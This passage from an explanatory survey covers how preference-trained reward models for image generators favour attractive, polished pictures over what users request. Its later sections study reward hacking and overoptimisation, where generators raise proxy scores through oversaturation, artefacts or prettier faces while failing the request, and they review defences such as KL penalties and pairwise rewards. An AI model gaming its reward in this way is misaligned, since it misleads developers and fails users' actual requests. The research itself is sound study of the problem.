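| HPSv3 | Yes | 38.1% | 0.39 |

CLIP and BLIP, the networks that most of these reward models started from, did better than every model trained on votes, so the requests were not too hard for small networks to match with pictures. HPSv3 did worse than chance, usually giving the higher score to the attractive picture that didn't match the request.

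The accuracies probably overstate how good the better scorers are. CLIP's accuracy and F1 together imply that the picture from the rewritten caption was the right answer in at least nine pairs out of ten, so a scorer that always chose the uglier picture would also do well. AUROC, the area under a curve that compares correct and false detections, does not depend on how often each answer is right. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect scorer. Ranking the scorers by AUROC gives much the same order, except that ImageReward moves above HPS and almost level with PickScore. PickScore's accuracy is very close to that of GPT-5 Chat (85.3%), so training on votes does not always produce a failure as severe as HPSv3's.

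In a narrower test, Guo and colleagues edited happy faces to look angry, afraid or sad, then had reward models score both versions against a prompt describing the negative emotion. HPSv3 scored the correct face higher in 19% of cases for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness. BLIP did so in 96%, 79% and 95% of cases. Because the two pictures differed in little besides the expression, this is better evidence that HPSv3 gives cheerful pictures higher scores regardless of the prompt.

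They also collected 2,928 real photographs with deliberate blur, grain or extreme exposure. For each one, a generator made a clean picture of the same subject from a prompt that left out the effect. HPSv3 then scored both images against a prompt that requested the effect, and gave the clean picture 5.9 points more on average, on a scale of roughly 0 to 15.

The comparison with famous art is less convincing because the paintings and the generated images had different prompts, and training on votes does not make scores comparable across prompts. About 10,000 real paintings averaged 5.86 on HPSv3, below most modern generators, and Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23.

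### Whether training overrides the request

To test the third step, Guo and colleagues compared generators before and after preference training. They used HPSv3 to score the pictures from the rewritten captions against the original captions. A large drop in score meant the generator had made the picture less conventionally attractive, as requested. Flux Dev's score fell by 3.2 points, while the score of DanceFlux, the same generator after GRPO training on HPSv2.1 and CLIP scores, fell by only 1.1. In about 64% of cases, DanceFlux's picture from the rewritten caption fitted the request no better than its picture from the original caption.

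Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium gave a more mixed result. Its score fell by 5.2 points before training on PickScore and by 2.8 afterwards, so the pictures stayed more polished after training. But the number of successful pictures was not significantly lower (p = 0.57). The score of a version trained on GenEval's object checks fell by 4.9 points, nearly as much as before training. The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that training on average taste pulls pictures towards that taste, and that with some rewards and training runs this effect is strong enough to override the request.

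Guo and colleagues also worry about "reversed alignment", in which users learn to want what the model gives them. In their conference poster, they add that polished pictures could fill people's feeds, shape their taste and so influence the votes in the next dataset. They do not measure either effect.

### How HPSv3 chose its annotators

The average preference a reward model learns depends on who votes and which votes its developers keep. Annotators for HPSv3 first had to agree with professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. Ma and colleagues then kept a pair only if their confidence in the annotators' choice exceeded 95%. In one published example, eight of nine annotators agreed and the confidence was 98%, so a pair with a six-to-four split would be unlikely to pass.

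Both filters are useful because they remove careless votes, but they also remove people with unusual taste and pairs on which careful people disagree. In the card example, the filter would drop the 60–40 pairs and leave those where nearly everyone preferred the same card, so the model would hardly learn that some users like muted colours.

Guo and colleagues criticise these filters but overstate how much data the confidence rule covers. The rule applied to about 652,000 of the 1.5 million training pairs. A filtering model selected another 250,000, and the rest came from Pick-a-Pic (the votes behind PickScore), ImageReward's data and the choices of Midjourney users.

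The annotators were also fairly young, with 89% aged 18 to 40. Ma and colleagues count this as an advantage because people that age know current fashions. A sample this young may suit a company that sells to young adults, but it is a weak basis for a standard presented as covering everyone.

Ma and colleagues also selected the pictures. They added real photographs as an upper bound on quality, keeping the top 10% in each category by an automatic aesthetic score. They had retrained the scorer on their own annotations because an existing one strongly favoured oil paintings. A deliberately grainy photograph would have had little chance of entering the dataset as an example of high quality.

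### Popular defaults and rare requests

One objection to Guo and colleagues is that a popular style serves most people. Suppose preference training makes pictures 1 point better for 99 users in 100 and 5 points worse for the other. The average gain is still 0.94 points, which a developer might reasonably accept.

Requests for ugly pictures may also be rare. Guo and colleagues used a model to write their prompts from descriptions of bad pictures, and they do not measure how often users want such pictures. Their failure rates therefore apply to this kind of request, not to ordinary use. Some of the traits, such as blur, are usually faults. Guo and colleagues reply that even blur can be deliberate, and that developers should not sacrifice a minority's wishes to please the majority.

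Both objections justify a default, but a default applies only to what the user has not specified. If a user asks for a cake without mentioning the light, a bright picture is a sensible guess, but the popularity of bright pictures does not justify drawing one when the user asks for a dim picture. A generator can apparently both choose sensible defaults and follow requests that depart from them. People judged Nano Banana correct on 93% of GenEval's ordinary prompts, and it also responded most strongly to the rewritten captions, with a drop of 9.4 points on HPSv3.

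A developer might therefore keep a popular default and let users reduce its strength. In their poster, Guo and colleagues call for this kind of user control, more diverse annotators, and openness about what the reward measures. Labels on training prompts could also switch off a reward for sharpness when the user wants blur.

### Rewards for individual users

Another reply is to give each user a personal reward. Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalize at Test Time*, describe a picture $x$ for prompt $c$ by 50 visual scores $s(c, x)$ that all users share, and give each user $u$ a list of weights $\lambda_u$:

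$$r_u(c, x) = \lambda_u^{\top} s(c, x)$$

Suppose there are only two scores, for colour and detail. Card A scores 2 for colour and 1 for detail, and card B scores 1 and 2. Ana's weights are 1 and 0.2, so A gets 2.2 and B gets 1.4. Ben's weights are −0.5 and 1, so A gets 0 and B gets 1.5. If the designer averages their weights to 0.25 and 0.6, A gets 1.1 and B gets 1.45, so Ana receives the card she likes less.

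Bai and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry model to fit the weights $\lambda_u$ to a user's past choices. They split $\lambda_u$ into a part common to all users and a personal deviation, and penalise large deviations so that a few odd choices do not distort the reward.

Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, collected about 70,000 ratings, with 15 people rating each picture, and trained a network that also receives information about the user. The reward model in *Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) infers criteria from a user's past choices before it compares two pictures. The table shows how often each method predicted which of two pictures a user would prefer.

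| Method and test | Personal reward | General reward |
|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues, 631 Pick-a-Pic users | about 77% | about 69% |
| Maerten and colleagues, new users | 66.3% | 64.3% |
| Maerten and colleagues, known users, pairs that divide people | 61.4% | 50% (chance) |
| Maerten and colleagues, new users, pairs that divide people | 55.2% | 50% (chance) |
| *Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation*, Pick-a-Pic | 62–64% | 60% |
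| *Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation*, own benchmark | 85% | 68% |

The 77% applies to users who had made at least 11 choices for training, most of whom had made more than 60. For new users, the gain over HPSv3 in the second row is only two points. The pairs that divide people are the most informative, because a reward that gives each picture one score cannot match both sides' preferences. On these pairs, the personal reward beats chance by 11 points for people whose ratings it learned from and by 5 for newcomers. The 85% in the last row seems to come from a very small test, since nearly all the scores on that benchmark are multiples of 1/53. The benchmark also excludes picture sets that were unlikely to divide users.

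Predicting a choice is easier than producing a picture the user likes. Bai and colleagues used each personal reward to adjust the starting noise of Stable Diffusion 3.5. GPT-5.5, which judged in place of the users from a profile of each user's taste, preferred the resulting pictures to those made without the adjustment in 63% of comparisons.

In a study by Maerten and colleagues, a language model reworded prompts over several rounds, keeping the wording whose picture the reward scored highest. Six users whose ratings had trained the reward then compared the results. Their comparisons give Elo ratings, which are Bradley-Terry scores in different units. A lead of $D$ points predicts winning a share $1/(1 + 10^{-D/400})$ of comparisons.

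| Pictures chosen to raise | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| The viewer's own personal reward | 1065 |
| Another person's personal reward | 1038 |
| Nothing (original prompt) | 1016 |
| HPSv3 | 959 |
| Q-Align, a general quality score | 922 |

A viewer's own reward beat another person's by 27 points, or about 54% of comparisons. Personal taste therefore accounted for more than half of the 49-point gain over the original pictures. These viewers preferred the originals to the pictures chosen for HPSv3, so a strong general reward can fail to predict even popular taste.

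Personal rewards address only part of the complaint by Guo and colleagues. Someone who has always chosen sharp photographs may ask for a blurry one, and a reward fitted to their past choices could still favour sharpness. The reward has to give the prompt more weight than either the user's usual taste or the average rater's. A personal reward also requires the developer to record each user's choices, which Bai and colleagues warn may reveal sensitive information.

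Some methods represent disagreement without identifying users. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) learn a set of reward functions that disagree in the same proportions as the annotators. If 60% of people prefer the bright card over the muted one, 60% of the reward functions should score it higher. Each function can be used to train a separate model, so some models would still generate muted cards.

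*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) distinguishes matching the distribution of answers in a population from adapting to a specified person or viewpoint. If 60% of voters prefer bright cards, a generator that draws bright cards 60% of the time matches the voters as a group, but it still gives someone who wants a muted card the wrong style more often than not.

### Attractive faces and judgements of quality

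Guo and colleagues distinguish taste from quality, but people may find it hard to judge the two separately. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) tested this with 47 participants, who each ranked 20 sets of four faces. The instructions described all the faces as AI-generated, although two in each set were real photographs. Some participants ranked by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". Everyone then rated how attractive each face was.

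The main analysis compared only the two real photographs in each set, which should not differ much in fidelity. Participants tended to rank the face they found more attractive as the better image, whether the instruction mentioned fidelity (p = 0.0018) or aesthetic preference (p = 0.0006). The effect was smaller under the fidelity instruction (p = 0.028), so careful wording reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so the ranking may have influenced the rating.

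Mannering and colleagues then looked for the same bias in reward models. They used an image editor to change 40 facial attributes, one at a time, in 100 photographs, and measured how each model's score correlated with the strength of the edit. Attractiveness had the strongest correlation for HPSv2.1 (0.68), PickScore (0.64), HPSv3 (0.52) and MPS (0.49, tied with a pointy nose). For ImageReward, its correlation was 0.30, and three other attributes had stronger correlations.

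Several of the reward models started from CLIP, but CLIP itself did not show this pattern, which suggests that the votes introduced the bias. The instructions to voters may explain why ImageReward differs. Its annotators ranked images by how well they matched the text, by fidelity and by harmlessness, whereas Pick-a-Pic told people to click the image they personally preferred.

The editor may have changed more than attractiveness, so the unedited photographs are an important check. On two sets of real faces, HPSv3's scores had a correlation of 0.35 with attractiveness labels, which means attractiveness accounts for about 12% of the variation in score. Mannering and colleagues also cite *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026), which audited the LAION-Aesthetics predictor, another automatic scorer, and found that it scored pictures of women higher than pictures of men.

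The bias can override a prompt. Mannering and colleagues generated 5,000 pictures from the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and adjusted the starting noise for 20 steps to raise the HPSv2.1 score. The faces' predicted attractiveness, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.15 to 0.87 for the generator PixArt-α and from 0.49 to 0.69 for SDXL-Turbo. HPSv2.1 takes the prompt as input and should score pictures higher when they match it, but its score rose as the match got worse.

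The adjustment also changed the apparent gender and age of some faces. In a smaller run of 300 pictures, a classifier labelled 61 faces male before the adjustment and female afterwards, while only 3 changed from female to male. Nearly all the faces that changed age group became younger. A user who asks for an ordinary middle-aged man might get someone younger and better looking, or a woman.

### Removing attractiveness from the score

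Mannering and colleagues also tried to correct the scores after training. With $S$ for the original score and $A$ for the face's predicted attractiveness, they use

$$\hat S = S + \beta_0 A + \beta_1$$

and choose $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ to minimise

$$\|S - \hat S\|^2 + \lambda\, I(A; \hat S)$$

The mutual information $I$ is zero when a face's attractiveness gives no information about its corrected score. The other term keeps the new scores close to the old ones. Suppose $\beta_0$ is −2 and $\beta_1$ is 0. A face with a score of 11.0 and an attractiveness of 0.9 drops to 9.2, and a face with a score of 10.2 and an attractiveness of 0.4 drops to 9.4, so their order reverses.

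They set the two numbers using 1,000 pictures from each generator and tested them on 9,000 others. For HPSv3 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation with attractiveness fell from 0.33 to 0.09. Across four reward models and five generators, the correlations ranged from 0.07 to 0.35 before the correction, and none was above 0.11 after it.

The correction takes little compute, but any bias in the attractiveness predictor, which agreed with the labels on only 81% of test faces, carries over to the corrected scores. The correction also assumes that the prompt doesn't mention attractiveness. If a user asks for a glamorous film star, the score should depend on attractiveness. Mannering and colleagues did not train a generator on the corrected scores, so it is unclear whether the bias would return through something the predictor misses.

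### Leaderboards built from the same kind of votes

Developers often cite leaderboards as evidence that preference training worked. These leaderboards usually turn votes like those on Arena's website into Elo ratings, as *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) describes. If voters favour attractive faces, generators that draw them will get higher ratings.

To see how large the effect could be, Mannering and colleagues used their participants' answers to build two sets of faces, one of less attractive real photographs and one of more attractive AI-generated faces. Over 10,000 simulated rankings, the AI-generated set led by about 124 Elo points, equivalent to winning about two thirds of comparisons. When they paired more attractive photographs with less attractive AI-generated faces, the photographs led by only 12 points, though the difference in attractiveness was also much smaller. Because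 they chose the faces to create these matchups, the results show that attractiveness can skew a leaderboard but don't measure how much it skews any existing one.

The reward and the leaderboard can share a bias. Suppose preference training makes a generator follow prompts less well, which lowers its score on the voters' scale by 0.3, but also makes its faces more attractive, which raises the score by 0.8. A reward model that has learned the voters' taste will show a gain of 0.5. The leaderboard will show the same gain, as an Elo lead of about 87 points or a win rate of 62%. With 10,000 votes, the standard error of that win rate is only about half a percentage point. Collecting more votes would reduce this random error but not the shared bias.

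Mannering and colleagues found that 10 of the 18 generators on one open-weight leaderboard in August 2026 had received some preference training, 3 had not, and the other 5 had unclear documentation. The same kind of judgement therefore often enters both training and evaluation, though this doesn't show that any generator earned its rank by producing attractive faces.

Human votes can still expose a reward's errors when the voters do not share them. The six people in the study by Maerten and colleagues preferred the original pictures to those chosen for their HPSv3 scores, which exposed an error in that reward. Votes would be much less likely to expose a reward's preference for pretty faces, because the voters share it.

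The choice of evaluator affects how DanceFlux compares with other models. DanceFlux was trained with HPSv2.1, and HPSv3, whose training data include many of the same votes, gives it higher scores than Flux Dev. In the poster by Guo and colleagues, HPSv3 also scored DanceFlux above FLUX.1 Krea on all 20 pairs from prompts about subjects such as war and pollution. Guo and colleagues used BLIP, which was not trained on preference votes, to check whether generated faces had the requested expression. DanceFlux scored higher than Flux Dev on happy faces (0.61 against 0.50) but much lower on angry ones (0.27 against 0.51).

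## How optimisation reopens the gap between reward and intent

A score that matched human judgements before training can stop matching them once a model is trained to maximise it. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, an adage from economics that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

### Reward hacking and problems that resemble it

In reward hacking, the reward rises but the user is no better off, or is worse off. Examples are the redundant boxes in VLM-R1 and the numbers that Black and colleagues' generator wrote into its pictures. The table compares reward hacking with problems that can look similar.

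| | Reward | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Rises | Stays the same or falls |
| Noisy reward | Rises | Rises by less |
| Accepted trade-off | Rises | Rises overall, though one quality gets worse |
| Failure to generalise | Rises on training inputs, stays low on new ones | Rises on training inputs, stays low on new ones |

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out what noise alone would do. Suppose the reward $\hat X$ is the true value $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, and both are normally distributed. The expected true value of outputs with reward $\hat x$ is then

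$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat X = \hat x] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(\hat x - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X)+\text{Var}(Z)}$$

If the true value and the noise have equal variance, half of every gain in reward is a gain in true value. More noise shrinks that share but never makes it negative, so noise of this kind can't fully explain a case where the true value falls while the reward rises.

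A trade-off differs from reward hacking only in what the developer intended. If a developer trains on an OCR reward knowing that the posters will become plainer, because users mainly need legible text, the loss of visual appeal is a trade-off. The same change is reward hacking if users also wanted attractive posters and nobody had considered this. An overall score may not reveal reward hacking. *CriticHack* (2026), which tests visual rewards for robots, describes training in which the success rate rose while one specific kind of failure also became more common.

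A designer can recognise a failure to generalise by checking how the reward scores the bad outputs. For example, a generator trained on animals may draw poor bridges. If the bridges score low, the reward is working and the model needs more varied prompts. If they score high, the reward is at fault.

### When a proxy can mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the average proxy reward that a model $\pi$ earns and $J_2(\pi)$ its average true reward. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of models $\Pi$, if the set contains models $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

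$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Replacing $\pi$ with $\pi'$ would then raise the proxy and lower the true reward. If the set contains no such pair of models, the rewards are unhackable.

Their main result assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current situation and action. If $\Pi$ contains every model that can act at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all models identically or if one of them gives every model the same value. Any informative proxy that ranks models differently from the true reward is therefore hackable. The result also holds for smaller sets that contain an open set, which roughly means some model together with every slight change to its probabilities. Restricting $\Pi$ to models that score close to the maximum on the proxy does not avoid the problem, because those models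 also include an open set.

Suppose a perfect birthday card is worth 1 to the user, a card with a small fault 0.5 and a useless card 0. An all-or-nothing reward scores them 1, 0 and 0, so it never ranks a worse card above a better one. But a model that always draws cards with a small fault has an average value to the user of 0.5 and an average reward of 0. A model that draws a perfect card 30% of the time and a useless one otherwise averages 0.3 on both. Training would favour the second model, although the first is better for the user on average.

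Skalse and colleagues also prove that for any finite set of models that don't all behave the same, every true reward has an informative, unhackable proxy that is not equivalent to it. If each available model always drew just one kind of card, the all-or-nothing reward would be such a proxy. This exception offers little reassurance, because a real generator draws at random and training adjusts its probabilities gradually.

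Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward will not necessarily be hacked. Their definition counts any pair of models that the proxy ranks in the wrong order, including pairs that training would never reach. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more practical definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates in a formula. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of a reference model, which can be the model before training. Hacking occurs if the model with the highest possible proxy reward then has a lower true reward than the reference model. By this definition, a run that ends with a slightly higher true reward than it started with is not hacked, even if it produced a much better model along the way.

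### Qualities that the reward leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give conditions under which training on an incomplete reward must eventually do harm. Their argument has three premises:

1. The user values several qualities, but the reward depends on only some of them.
2. The qualities compete for something limited, so beyond some point one can rise only if another falls.
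3. Training raises the reward as far as it can go.

Full optimisation pushes every quality that the reward omits to its minimum. If one of these qualities were still above its minimum, the model could lower it and use the freed capacity to raise a rewarded quality, so the reward would not yet be at its maximum.

Suppose an image generator divides 10 units of capacity between colour, $c$, and object shape, $s$. The user values the result at $\sqrt c + \sqrt s$, but the reward is only $\sqrt c$.

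| Colour | Shape | Reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

Moving a little capacity from shape to colour adds $1/(2\sqrt c)$ to the true value per unit moved and subtracts $1/(2\sqrt s)$. The true value rises until these two rates are equal at $c = 5$, then falls. The reward rises throughout, so the reward curve does not show this turning point.

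Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a stronger result, in which the true value falls below any given level. This requires that moving far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable (formally, that the feasible states above any given value form a compact set). It also requires that some omitted quality can fall far enough. In the example, shape cannot go below zero, so the true value stops falling at 3.16.

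### How well the premises fit image models

A reward for pictures nearly always leaves out some quality that matters, but training on it need not harm that quality at first, because a pretrained generator may have spare capacity. Suppose a generator has 10 units of capacity and uses only 2 for colour and 4 for shape. Training it on a reward for colour alone can raise colour to 6 units without reducing shape, and the true value rises from 3.41 to 4.45. Harm becomes possible only once the spare capacity is used up. A generator that starts at the best balance, with 5 units for each, gets worse from the first step.

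Training a generator to improve one quality can also improve another. One that learns to draw rackets a detector can recognise may learn to draw them properly. But qualities that are correlated in ordinary pictures may not stay correlated during training. For example, even if colourful photographs are often well composed, a generator can add colour without improving the composition.

Early stopping avoids the third premise. In the table, stopping anywhere from $c = 2$ to $c = 8$ leaves the user at least as well off as before, but the designer needs something other than the reward to find the stopping point. In *ReDiF* (2025), which trains a fast generator to match a slower one, rewards stayed high or kept rising after the pictures had stopped improving. When a run continued past its planned length, the pictures developed artefacts that the reward did not penalise. *ReDiF* therefore chose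 the length using FID on held-out data.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also suggest stopping the model from changing qualities the reward omits, or regularly revising the reward to cover whatever the user currently cares about most.

### Overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues measured how true value rises and then falls as a language model is trained. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of texts, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on most of those labels. When they then trained a language model to maximise a proxy's score, that score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

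They describe the gold score as a function of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and the original. For RL, and for picking the best of $n$ samples, they found

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here $\alpha$ reflects how quickly the gold score improves at first, and $\beta$ how quickly the improvement wears off. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.25, the best-of-$n$ gain peaks at $d = 2$ and falls to zero at $d = 4$. Under the RL formula, the gain peaks at about 37% of the distance at which it falls to zero. Picking the best of eight samples gives a $d$ of only about 1.1, which may help explain why reward models can be useful for selecting images but still fail in RL.

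Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons led to better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies barely beat chance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the RL formula also fits methods that train a language model directly on preferences, so overoptimisation occurs even without a separate reward model.

Image generators show a similar pattern. *GRPO-Guard* (2025) observes that the proxy and the true goal typically agree for only a short period of training. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the generator FLUX.1-dev with HPSv2 as the reward. The reward kept rising, but around step 160 the pictures became severely oversaturated. With UnifiedReward instead, the pictures gradually became unnaturally dark.

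The HPSv2 run also shows that such a decline can be hard to detect, because other quality scores can rise at the same time. On UniGenBench, where Gemini 2.5 Pro checks pictures against explicit requirements, the score fell from 61.3 to 58.8. Yet three quality scores that were not used in training rose: ImageReward from 1.27 to 1.34, PickScore from 22.42 to 22.62 and an aesthetic score from 6.13 to 6.20.

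### Four rewards and one shared failure

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, compared the effects of several rewards on the same generator, Janus-Pro. They trained it for about 3,000 steps on each of the following:

| Reward | What improved | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| HPS, a preference reward model | HPS and aesthetic scores | Oversaturated colours, worse match with the prompt |
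| Grounding DINO, an object detector | Detection of the requested objects | Simple, object-centred scenes, less variety and realism |
| ORM, a judging model fine-tuned to check the prompt | Match with the prompt | Much the same as with the detector |
| HPS and Grounding DINO together | Both, moderately and more steadily | Colours still oversaturated |

With HPS alone, the measurements began to collapse shortly after step 1,200. Under all four rewards, the generator also drew distorted objects, such as bent tennis rackets, people with duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head.

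To find out why training did not remove these distortions, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures, each with one clean picture and one with visible artefacts. In the table's accuracy figures, a tie counts as half right.

| Scorer | Clean picture higher | Tie | Distorted picture higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
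| DeQA (image quality) | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

Similar accuracies can come from different faults. HPS nearly always gave the two pictures different scores, but it ranked them correctly only about half the time. Grounding DINO gave equal scores to 71% of the pairs and was usually right about the rest. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes such ties to compressing many human values into one score, so that very different outputs receive the same reward. If a clean and a distorted picture tie, GRPO gives them the same advantage, which does nothing to make the distortion rarer. Using MANIQA as the reward would encourage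 the distortion on most of these pairs.

The researchers added ArtifactReward, the last row, themselves. It uses the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B to judge whether a picture contains unrealistic artefacts. The reward is the probability of "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". An automatic procedure improved the wording of the yes/no question using about 200 labelled pictures. If those pictures overlap with the test pairs, the 80% figure is somewhat too high.

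Hong and colleagues then tested the trained generators on WISE, a benchmark of prompts that require knowledge of the world. GPT-4o rates each picture, and the overall WiScore is 70% consistency with the prompt, 20% realism and 10% aesthetic quality. These are the results for the version of Janus-Pro with 1 billion parameters:

| Training reward | Consistency | Realism | Aesthetic | WiScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
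| None (starting model) | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| HPS | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| HPS + ArtifactReward | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Grounding DINO + ArtifactReward | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| ORM | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| ORM + ArtifactReward | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| HPS + Grounding DINO | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| All three | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.40 |

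Every flawed reward still raised the overall score and even improved realism, which is consistent with a weak starting model that had unused capacity. Visible hacking therefore does not prove that training was a mistake. ArtifactReward raised realism further in every run, but in the HPS run it lowered the aesthetic score from 0.61 to 0.55, which Hong and colleagues attribute to less exaggerated colours.

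The 7-billion-parameter version started higher, and HPS training lowered its WiScore from 0.469 to 0.451. Realism fell from 0.547 to 0.475, while the aesthetic score rose from 0.553 to 0.653. With equal weights for consistency, realism and aesthetic quality, the average would have risen slightly, from 0.511 to 0.515. Whether this run counts as reward hacking therefore depends on how much realism matters to the user. Adding ArtifactReward brought the WiScore to 0.488.

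Models judged the pictures in these benchmarks, so the results do not directly show how people would rate them. ArtifactReward may also open its own gap between reward and intent, because its question concerns faults and does not mention the prompt, so a picture of a blank wall could score well. A generator trained on it for long enough might also learn to produce the kinds of distortion that Qwen2.5-VL-7B misses.

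### KL penalties and extreme errors

A KL penalty keeps the model near its starting point, where the reward is usually most reliable. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked much like early stopping. The gold score depended on how far the model had moved, and the penalty did not improve it at any given distance, though they caution that other training settings might give different results. According to *GRPO-Guard*, a heavy penalty can also slow real improvement.

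Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that a KL penalty can fail completely if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed. They write the reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value and $X$ the error. A heavy-tailed error satisfies

$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\,P(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for all } t > 0$$

so extremely large errors are rare but not as rare as an exponential curve would make them. In that case, some model earns an arbitrarily high reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence, with a true value no better than at the start.

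Suppose the chance that the error in a picture's reward exceeds $x$ is $1/x^3$. One picture in a billion then has an error above 1,000. If training raises that share to one in a thousand, the average reward rises by about 1 or more, while the KL divergence is only about 0.013. If training instead gives one picture in a million an error above a million, the gain is the same, but the KL divergence is below 0.00003. Nearly all the pictures stay as they were, so the true value hardly changes. With a light-tailed error, where the chance is $e^{-x}$, the same gain would require a KL divergence of about 1 at either error threshold.

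Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty raises the true value without bound if the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit. They acknowledge that the two seem not to be independent in practice. For instance, a reward model that scores colourful pictures too high makes errors that depend on the picture's content.

Their tests of two language reward models suggested light tails. They did not test image rewards, but many of those, such as IoU and the OCR reward, are bounded, which rules out the extreme case but not ordinary hacking. The decorative border discussed earlier earned only 2 undeserved points, yet ideal training with a KL penalty could raise its share from 0.1% of pictures to 96%.

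A KL penalty also restrains both wanted and unwanted changes. If the starting model draws hands badly, the penalty slows their correction as well as the spread of new artefacts.

*Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) restrains optimisation differently, by replacing a picture's reward with the lowest reward among slightly altered versions of it. An isolated spike in the reward then has little effect, which should help with errors that disappear when the picture changes slightly. For PickScore, sharper rewards were associated with lower human preference (correlation −0.80). But a broad bias towards strong colours would remain, because slightly altered versions of an oversaturated picture are still oversaturated.

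### Pairwise rewards

Wang, Li and colleagues blame much of the hacking in their FLUX.1-dev runs on the division by the standard deviation in GRPO, which turns trivial score differences into large advantages. Their method, Pref-GRPO, has a judging model compare every pair of pictures in a group of $G$ and uses each picture's win rate as its reward:

$$w_i = \frac{\text{number of comparisons that picture } i \text{ wins}}{G-1}$$

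The explanation is incomplete because GRPO then normalises these win rates in the usual way. If four pictures have a clear order, their win rates are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, however little the pictures differ. The best picture always gets an advantage of +1.34, so a trivial difference can still have a large effect.

Win rates limit the influence of a single extreme score. If one picture in a group of eight scores far above seven nearly equal ones, its ordinary advantage is about +2.65, but with win rates it is at most about +1.53. An extremely high score caused by a flaw in the reward model therefore produces a smaller advantage.

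The experiments separate the effect of win rates from the effect of a better judge:

| Reward for FLUX.1-dev | UniGenBench |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.3 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.6 |
| Win rates computed from UnifiedReward scores | 64.3 |
| Pref-GRPO, with a judge that compares pictures directly | 69.5 |

Turning the same scores into win rates removed much of the drift towards dark pictures but raised the benchmark score by only 0.7 points. Most of the gain came with the change of judge. With a group of eight, the comparisons increased the time spent computing rewards from 3 to 7 seconds per training step.

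When the researchers reversed 10% of the comparisons at random, the score fell only to 67.9. Unlike a consistent bias, random mistakes partly cancel out. If the judge slightly favours darker pictures, the darkest picture in each group tends to win, and training keeps making the pictures darker. This drift does not appear in the reward curve because the average win rate is always 0.5. Win rates also cannot correct a fault that every picture in a group has, because there is no picture without the fault to rank higher.

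### Relative rewards

A bias can also affect a picture's score whatever the prompt. Shen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, report that HPSv2 favours reddish pictures, PickScore purple ones and ImageReward overexposed ones. Their method, SRPO, scores the same picture with two versions of the prompt, one that adds a wanted quality and one that adds an unwanted quality, and uses the difference:

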